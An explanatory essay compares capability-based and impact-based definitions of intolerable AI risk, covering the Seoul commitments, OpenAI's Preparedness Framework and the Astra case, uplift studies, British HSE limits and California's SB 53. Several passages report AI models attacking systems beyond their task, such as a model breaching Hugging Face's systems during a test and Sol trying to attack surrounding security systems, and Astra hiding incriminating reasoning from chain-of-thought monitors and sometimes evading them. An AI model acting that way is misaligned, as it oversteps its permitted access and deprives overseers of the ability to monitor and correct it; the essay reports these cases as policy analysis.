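# Intolerable AI Risk: Defined by Model Capabilities or by Impact

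## What intolerable risk means in AI policy

In AI policy, an intolerable risk is one that a developer or government judges so severe that a system must not be developed or used unless the risk is first reduced. Two examples show the range of risks the term might cover. In the first, a general-purpose AI model can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a biological weapon. Making the weapon this way would be malicious use, meaning deliberate use of a model to cause harm. A single success could kill a great many people, and the risk depends heavily on whether the model can give that help. In the second, thousands of firms use software that wrongly rejects qualified job applicants. Nobody intends harm, no single rejection is a disaster, and the software need not be sophisticated. If the harm becomes severe, it does so by adding up over many decisions, so it is called cumulative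 harm.

The weapon case is realistic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. Hardly anyone denies that a risk of this kind could be intolerable. There is much less agreement on whether the hiring tool could ever pose an intolerable risk, and following that disagreement requires a few terms.

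### Hazard, risk and deployment

Bengio and colleagues, like most writers on the subject, define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. A hazard with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people has the same expected toll, one death a year, as a hazard that is certain to kill exactly one person every year, but few people would regard the two as equally tolerable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators who limit deaths seldom rely on a single expected value. They more often state several pairs of likelihood and severity, which allows a stricter limit on the accidents that would kill the most people.

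Older industries have put figures on tolerable and intolerable risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, operators must usually reduce the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which means spending on safety until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. AI has no agreed figures of this sort. Its record of accidents is short, and a general-purpose model can fail, or help someone do harm, in ways its makers did not foresee.

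Severity also needs a unit. The usual ones are deaths and dollars, which suit weapons and cyberattacks well, but the right unit for a wrongful rejection is less obvious. Koessler and colleagues cover only public safety and security, though they think the same tools would probably work for many other harms to society.

Risk can also be located in the model, the system or its deployment. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window or a content filter, and deployment means putting that system to use with real people. The company that builds the model is the developer, and the organisation that puts it to use is the deployer. The same language model poses different risks in a chatbot whose filters block questions about pathogens and in a product that ranks CVs for a bank, even though its abilities are the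 same in both.

For this reason, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves. An ability to find software flaws leads to damage only when somebody wants to use it and the target has weak defences. They make this argument about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and exclude algorithmic bias and job losses. But the same reasoning applies to the excluded harms. For example, the harm a flawed hiring tool does depends on how many employers rely on it, whether a person checks its decisions, and whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

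### The Seoul promises

Jackson and colleagues trace the effort to set thresholds for intolerable AI risk to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which followed a first summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park six months earlier. On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's page for the commitments (2024) shows that further organisations had joined by February 2025.

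The commitments are voluntary. According to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It also agreed to check whether its models had crossed these thresholds, explain how it had chosen them, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

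Under this wording, a severe risk becomes intolerable only if safeguards fail to bring it down. The EU's AI Act has a similar-sounding category of "unacceptable risk", but as Jackson and colleagues point out, the Act prohibits certain AI systems outright rather than merely asking for safeguards. The companies' promises also cover only frontier AI, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. A hiring tool built on such a model might therefore be covered, but a simple tool built only to score CVs would not be, however many people it harmed.

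On 22 May, ministers from 27 nations and a representative of the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) describe this as an intent to define the same thresholds that the companies had promised. That is a fair reading of the purpose, although the ministers wrote "severe" and never "intolerable". Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, distinguished the two tasks in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes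 AI Seoul Summit* (2024). She said companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work out where risks become severe.

Neither group specified what a threshold had to be based on. A footnote to the companies' pledge, reproduced in a forum post from the time, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, lets them define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts, "and/or other relevant risk ...". The ministers' criteria were at least as broad. They included a model's propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do), the wider system a deployer might build it into, and its reach, such as whether a bad hiring tool is used by one firm or by thousands.

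However, the ministers' only examples of severe risk were help with chemical or biological weapons and a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight. Anyone who wants to confine intolerable risk to dangerous abilities can cite these examples, although the criteria can support a broader definition. The footnote's one constraint is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which in practice favours thresholds based on things a developer can test in its own laboratory.

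Governments and experts were slow to settle which AI risks are intolerable. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed session at the 2025 Athens Roundtable where 76 experts from 16 countries were still trying to identify which risks are unacceptable.

### Kinds of threshold

Most of this literature uses "threshold" to mean a point, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer must investigate further, add safeguards or stop. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of frontier models, distinguishes four kinds of threshold.

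- A compute threshold concerns the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The EU AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk, and places extra duties on their developers.
- A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.
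- A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues offer a template: a model must not raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points.
- An outcome threshold names the results that a developer must prevent, together with scenarios in which someone misuses the model to bring them about. The Forum cites Meta's framework of February 2025. Testers using this approach ask whether the model would uniquely enable one of the scenarios.

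Training operations are easy to count, but the count reveals little about harm, since a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. A risk threshold refers to harm directly, but nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Capabilities fall between the two in both ease of measurement and closeness to harm, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that most companies have settled on them. It also concedes that a capability threshold alone may miss how people use a system after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) goes further, arguing that even when companies tie capability thresholds to scenarios of harm, the thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside conditions that affect how great the risk is, such as who the attackers are.

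In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) define a capability threshold by a model's capabilities and adequate safeguards taken together, and reserve "red line" for a capability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They warn that other people use both terms differently. In autumn 2024 they put 98 statements to 166 experts, who generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes and that not every threshold should be based on properties of the model. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2, a single risk threshold for all unacceptable risks scored −0.67. Of the 45 participants in a parallel public consultation, 14 proposed thresholds based on deployment context or the number of users. The survey may understate support for such alternatives because, as Schuett, Choi and colleagues acknowledge, its questions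 about compute and capabilities could have suggested that thresholds should be about models.

### Which harms count, and what to measure

Arguments about thresholds often confuse the question of which harms are grave enough to justify stopping a model with the question of what a developer or regulator should measure to tell whether such a harm is likely. The first is a question of value and the second is one of method, so a policy can define intolerable risk by harm and still enforce that definition with a test of capabilities.

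Koessler and colleagues describe how to derive a capability threshold from a limit on harm. A company or regulator first sets the limit, then builds a risk model that maps the steps from an AI ability to the harm. It uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and that level becomes the capability threshold. In an invented example, a government will accept no more than one additional successful biological attack per century, or 0.01 a year, and two groups make a serious attempt each year. An AI model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. Specialists judge what sort of assistance would have that effect, perhaps reliable help with one difficult step in production, and the developer tests its models for the ability to give it. If the number of groups doubles, the permissible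 increase halves and the capability threshold has to come down, even though the limit on harm is the same.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because risk estimates are so poor. This recommendation is about what to measure, and it doesn't support the view that only harms from advanced capabilities should count. Likewise, the objection that nobody can measure discrimination in advance is about method, and it doesn't show that discrimination is never grave enough to stop a model.

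Not everyone accepts that the limit on harm should come first. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents from outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (an average of 0.70 on the same scale), while those from the private sector were close to neutral (−0.08). The conversion is also hard. At the French summit, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought AI developers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's account, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, several participants worried about translating between risk and capability thresholds. Participants also acknowledged that any answer to "how safe is safe enough?" contains value judgements, and the account adds that a precise-looking probability can conceal them.

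The hiring tool calls for different measurements. Employers buy it to rank CVs, so a test showing that it can rank them doesn't reveal a problem. The harm depends on how often the tool errs, against whom, and how widely employers use it. If it wrongly rejects 2 per cent of qualified applicants, one firm with 500 qualified applicants a year will wrongly reject 10 of them, and 5,000 such firms will wrongly reject 50,000. The software is the same in both cases, so it would get the same score on any test in the developer's laboratory. The developer could still learn something about the tool's errors before release, for instance by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, but somebody has to keep track of how many employers use the tool after it goes on sale.

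The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends a similar division of methods. It calls for tests before deployment and capability thresholds set in advance where consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. For effects that accumulate over time and leave longer to intervene, it recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment. A government that adopted both methods would still have to decide whether any number of wrongful rejections would be enough to take the hiring tool off the market, and if so, how many.

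## Defining intolerable risk by what a model can do

Under a capability-based definition, a developer decides in advance which abilities could lead to a catastrophe, tests its models for them, and adds safeguards or stops work if it finds them. OpenAI first published rules of this kind in December 2023. The second version, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes each step in enough detail to follow. In 2026, OpenAI had to apply the framework to a model that had crossed one of its highest thresholds.

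### From threat model to decision

The process begins with a threat model, which describes how an ability could lead to severe harm, including who would use it, what they would do with it, and what stops them now. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement here means a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that improves the model itself.

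Staff then turn each threat model into two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical model opens an unprecedented kind of route. In biology, a High model can meaningfully help people with only basic technical training make a known threat. A Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

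OpenAI then runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI checks the automated results with slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous help. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to improve a finished model's performance.

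A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews all the evidence and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. No score decides this automatically. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The safeguards have to address both malicious users and misaligned models, which cause harm themselves by acting against their developer's intentions. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, and limiting its riskiest abilities to trusted customers.

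Staff report on how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision based on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A board committee oversees that decision.

### Measuring uplift

The biology threshold depends on what counts as "meaningful" help, which researchers try to measure with uplift studies. Uplift is the difference a model makes to what people can achieve. In a typical study, researchers randomly split people with similar training into two groups and give everyone the same task. One group uses the AI model and the internet, and the other uses the internet alone. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use harmless tasks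 that require similar skills.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at an uplift of 20 percentage points and tests 100 people with the model and 100 without it. Thirty succeed in the first group and 18 in the second, so the measured uplift is 12 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 0 to 24 points, so the developer can't rule out that the true uplift is above the threshold. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between about 6 and 18 points, and the developer could rule out an uplift above the threshold.

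A cautious developer therefore considers the top of the interval as well as the middle. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to comply with European and Californian law, reports that the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

Small effects are much harder to measure. The invented limit on biological attacks in the previous section allowed a model to raise each group's chance of success by at most half a percentage point. If about 1 per cent of participants succeeded in each arm of a study, researchers would need roughly 12,000 people per arm to measure the uplift to within a quarter of a point either way. The participants would still be volunteers doing a stand-in task, and they may be more or less determined than a real attacker. These difficulties are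 a good practical reason to state a threshold as an ability that experts can recognise, even when the underlying worry is the probability of an attack.

The result also depends on what the control group can use. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A fixed baseline shows the total uplift, which a developer could miss if it compared each model only with its predecessor and found a small uplift every time. But the conditions of 2021 are increasingly hard to recreate, because ordinary search engines now return AI-written answers.

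### The five criteria applied to hiring

OpenAI tracks an area of ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Hiring discrimination does not meet all five of these criteria, which OpenAI drew partly from Meta's framework, so OpenAI does not track it. An example of such discrimination would be the hiring software from the previous section, if most of the qualified applicants it wrongly rejects belonged to one ethnic group.

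A risk is plausible if there is an identifiable path by which frontier AI enables a severe harm. The path to harm is easy to describe when employers buy software that gives one group lower scores and people in that group lose work and pay. That risk might meet the criterion if the software is built on a frontier model, but a simple scoring program would fail it however many people it harmed.

A risk is measurable only if capability tests closely track the potential for harm. Hiring discrimination clearly fails this condition. Bias in hiring software is a kind of error, and a more capable tool may have less of it. Testing the model also cannot show how many employers will use it.

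In the earlier example, 5,000 firms wrongly rejected 50,000 people in a year. If each rejection cost the applicant $10,000 in lost pay, the total would be $500 million. OpenAI's definition starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, and even $200 billion would be 400 times as much. An economist might put the damage lower still, because someone else usually gets the job and the pay. But the definition doesn't require the damage to come from a single event, so a large enough total across many employers and years could qualify in principle, if such losses should be added up at all.

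A harm is net new if nobody could have caused it at the same scale and for the same cost with the tools of 2021. Hiring discrimination doesn't seem to qualify, because employers discriminated long before then and many already used software to screen CVs. Its scale may be new if one model now turns away the same people at thousands of firms, but that depends on the market for hiring software, so testing the model wouldn't establish it.

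Finally, people must feel the harm immediately, or there must be no feasible way to remedy it. Discrimination may not meet this criterion, because it builds up over years, and regulators can order firms to stop while courts award compensation. But someone must first notice the problem, and a rejected applicant seldom learns how the software scored anyone else. Some losses, such as several years out of work at the start of a career, may also be impossible to remedy.

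Hiring discrimination therefore fails OpenAI's measurability criterion and very probably its novelty criterion, so it would be excluded even if the losses did reach $200 billion. The criteria favour harms that are new, sudden and detectable in a laboratory, and so can exclude very large harms that are none of these. This doesn't mean that OpenAI finds discrimination acceptable. OpenAI says that its wider safety work covers many harms below the severe level, and it studies bias in its products separately.

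### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion is a harder case, because it is an ability of the model itself and OpenAI used to track it. OpenAI removed it in the 2025 version of the framework, arguing that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks didn't fit its criteria. It said it would instead handle them through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

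Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and elsewhere, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion might be very dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies dropping a risk from their guidelines just as their systems approach it.

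An AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously defended the change. He said persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and is a more ambiguous danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. His argument has some merit. In experiments at Cornell and MIT that Goldman and Kahn mention, conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A campaign of lies might draw on the same ability, so a developer who measures how well a model persuades learns little about whether the result will be harmful.

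The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found only one criterion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that could technically justify excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted part of the reasoning behind it, since society can often cope with a harm after it has begun. But he objected that such a framework is meant to track dangers before they become serious, and that persuasion may not stay reversible as models improve. This is a sound objection to dropping the tests altogether, because a company that stops measuring an ability will find it harder to notice when the harm from it is no longer reversible.

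Manipulation has since returned as one of four categories of systemic risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, next to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for weapons and cyberattacks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand. So OpenAI now recognises the risk for legal purposes but has no capability threshold that would trigger safeguards against it.

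### What happened when Astra crossed the line

The first model to reach the framework's Critical threshold did so in cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The 2025 text contained no such standard, but OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

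On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began monitoring the model's actions wherever it could use tools. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the model's hacking ability.

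Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The incident exposed a weakness of any scheme that matches safeguards to estimated ability. If the estimate is too low, the safeguards will be too weak, and nobody may realise it until something goes wrong.

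OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI also said it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document mostly dating from 2023.

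On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI formally concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the host computer when the browser opened a web page. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system so that an ordinary user could gain full control. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had restarted the large training run on 28 August and that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

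Astra went on general release on 3 September. OpenAI restricted Astra's most powerful cyber functions and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

It is debatable whether OpenAI did what its framework required. The framework provided for a halt, but development only slowed, and smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls. In OpenAI's favour, in early August it had not confirmed the Critical level but only failed to rule it out, and by the time it confirmed that level, it had described the safeguards it thought such a model needed. However, it had not published the promised update to the framework by the time the model appeared. OpenAI alone also judged when its new safeguards were adequate, and so when the halt could end.

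The update still doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still working on a framework to codify its training practices. OpenAI's *Safety* page, which lists its safety announcements, shows no new version between 7 October and 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, follows the same three areas of ability as the 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the next day, is an overview of safeguards but does not carry the framework's name. The five criteria therefore still appear to be in force. The August announcement of the rewrite did not mention them, so it does not indicate whether they will be kept.

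### What a threshold decides

Astra reached the highest level in OpenAI's framework, and the company released it two days after saying so. By November such releases had become fairly routine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models, both of which it released, were Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and that one was also High in self-improvement.

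These releases are consistent with the framework. A capability threshold determines when a developer must add safeguards, and OpenAI notes in its 2025 text that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability. As under the Seoul commitments, whether risk is tolerable depends on the safeguards, so a model far above every capability threshold can still pose tolerable risk.

That judgement relies on different evidence from that used to show that a model has crossed a threshold. For Astra, much of it concerned propensity. OpenAI ran tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In a set of requests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent and Sol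 refused 59 per cent. Other safeguards would have to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers instructed Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI weighed this against the model's better behaviour in other tests and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Another company with the same results could have decided otherwise without breaking the framework's rules, because they don't specify how much remaining risk is acceptable.

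*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, had already identified this gap. It welcomed the clearer structure but criticized the safeguards sections for generally stating no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, told Goldman and Kahn that the race to the bottom was speeding up. The conditions provide some protection against such a race, but OpenAI could still come to tolerate a risk it would refuse today because another company had already taken it.

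### Other companies' frameworks

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, finds a similar structure across the industry. The shared elements include tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities, set times for running them, and conditions for halting development if dangerous abilities appear before safeguards are in place. But METR adds that each policy reflects its own approach to risk.

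The frameworks in force during 2025 all concentrated on catastrophes but differed in scope. Anthropic set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research. It kept cyberattacks under review without a formal threshold. Meta's framework, which defined its thresholds by outcomes, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind covered weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

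Google DeepMind's addition came five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. The two developers had access to much the same research but reached opposite conclusions about whether manipulation belongs in such a framework. A company using the capability-based method therefore still has to decide which harms are grave enough to look for. None of these companies set a threshold for discrimination in hiring or lending.

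### The case for a narrow scope

The best argument for keeping these frameworks narrow is that a developer can test for dangerous abilities while it still has time to act. The Frontier Model Forum and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung defend capability thresholds largely by arguing that capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

A recent case shows the advantage. SecureBio, a biological security organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the separate filters that OpenAI adds to its products rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused every time. SecureBio reported the weakness on 30 October, and before the public could use the model, OpenAI supplied a variant that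 refused every request in the test even without the filters.

Another reason to define intolerable risk by capabilities is that a developer has more control over what its model can do than over the harm that results. It can retrain the model, restrict access to it or decline to release it, but it cannot decide whether an employer lets a person review rejections or whether a court hears an applicant's complaint. A framework that made the developer answer for every eventual harm would contain promises the developer could not keep. This argument is weakened by the fact that developers can set conditions on use. OpenAI forbids political campaigning with its products and watches for violations. It could also forbid employers to reject applicants without human review, though it would have trouble checking that they complied.

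A narrow scope also keeps attention on the worst outcomes. OpenAI says that it set a high bar for severe harm so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Attention is limited because the same few experts and executives review every case. The safeguards for Astra also used a good deal of computing power and delayed its release. If the same group also had to rule on bias, privacy and misinformation, it might do all of its work less well. But this is an argument about how to organise a company, since a separate team with its own thresholds could handle discrimination without taking anyone away from work on biological weapons.

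The frameworks do not state how likely a catastrophe must be before it becomes intolerable, and all three reasons would be stronger if they did. OpenAI puts figures on severity, in deaths and dollars, but describes likelihood with words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". The 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not state an acceptable probability of catastrophe either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its section on accepting risk gives no number.

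Without a probability, nobody outside the company can check whether a narrow scope captures the largest risks. A one-in-400 chance each year of a cyberattack that does $200 billion of damage has the same expected cost as the earlier example of hiring software, with its invented cost of $500 million a year. If the true chance were one in 40, the cyberattack's expected cost would be ten times that of the hiring software, and at one in 4,000 it would be a tenth. There are good reasons to fear a single enormous loss more than its expected cost suggests, but a company ought to state its judgement of how much more.

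A company could publish the kind of risk limit that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend without changing how it tests for capabilities. Outsiders could then ask whether its thresholds were strict enough, and whether any harm it had left out exceeded the same limit.

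## Defining intolerable risk by the harm done

An impact-based definition treats a risk as intolerable when the harm to people, whether it has already happened or can reasonably be expected, exceeds a stated limit, regardless of how capable the system is. Hiring software that only counts keywords in a CV could therefore pose an intolerable risk, while a highly capable model would not if nobody could do serious harm with it.

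Rules of this kind take three forms, and each treats the hiring software differently. A limit on a single event covers accidents and attacks above a certain size, so it leaves out rejections that happen one at a time. A limit on total harm adds up a system's effects over a period, so enough wrongful rejections could breach it. A ban on a use prohibits a whole practice because lawmakers expect it to do harm, so nobody has to estimate the harm in a particular case.

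### Limits on a single event

Industrial safety regulators have used such limits the longest. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, decides which risks to allow. HSE rules out any activity that poses an unacceptable risk, whatever the activity's benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity.

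HSE sets numerical limits only for the risk of death. For members of the public, a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, the same figures as in the nuclear limits described earlier. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000 a year.

These figures are limits on the risk to an individual, and HSE has a separate criterion for disasters. At a major industrial site, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at once is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

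Suppose a chemical plant next to a housing estate could have such an accident in three ways: a tank bursts, a valve fails, or a lorry hits a pipe. Engineers put the yearly chances at 1 in 20,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 12,500. The total is 0.00005 + 0.0001 + 0.00008 = 0.00023, or about 1 in 4,300, which breaches the limit of 0.0002. A valve that fails half as often would cut the total to 0.00018, or about 1 in 5,600, and the plant would pass.

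It might still fail the individual limit. A resident who would die in every such accident faces the full risk of 1 in 5,600, well above the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the wind would carry the gas away from that resident's house half the time, the risk falls to about 1 in 11,000 and becomes just tolerable. Even then, the operator must make any further reductions that are reasonably practicable.

HSE based the disaster criterion on Canvey Island, an area of the Thames with several hazardous installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose the limit for workers because it roughly matched the risk that high-risk groups already ran. Both limits therefore reflect levels of danger that a society had decided to accept, in industries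 where engineers could estimate accident risks. Frontier AI has no precedent like Canvey Island, and HSE warns that the disaster criterion may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a stadium crush.

### American laws on frontier models

American lawmakers have settled on a similar number of casualties without stating a frequency. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model, or its release, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property exceeds $1 billion. The harm must arise from "a single incident", in which the model does at least one of the following:

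- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The list of causes excludes many serious harms. If a model helps somebody make a nerve agent that kills 60 people in a railway station, the case meets every part of the definition. If a hospital uses the same model to calculate doses and one night an error kills 60 patients, a court might well see a single incident, but the case falls outside the definition because dosing errors are not on the list. If the model gives bad medical advice that kills 1,000 people separately over a year, the case meets neither the single-incident requirement nor the cause requirement, even though far more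 people have died.

Hiring discrimination fits the definition even less well. Rejecting an applicant is not among the listed causes, each rejection is a separate event, and wages the applicant never earned may not count as lost property. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the catastrophic risks the law covers with more immediate ones such as bias and misinformation.

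SB 53 therefore mixes the two definitions. Lawmakers measured the catastrophe by its effects but required it to come about in ways that depend on what a model can do or tends to do. They also based the practical test on capabilities. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework that describes its thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung similarly derive a capability threshold from a limit on harm, but their method requires a probability, whereas SB 53 requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

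The threshold for a catastrophe was a matter of choice. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set it at more than 100 people, and the legislature later halved that number. California's financial threshold is also less than a hundredth of the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each company still decides which risks it would refuse to take. The law does not forbid a developer to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls for a federal law requiring companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under such a requirement, a definition of catastrophe would also serve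 as a definition of intolerable risk.

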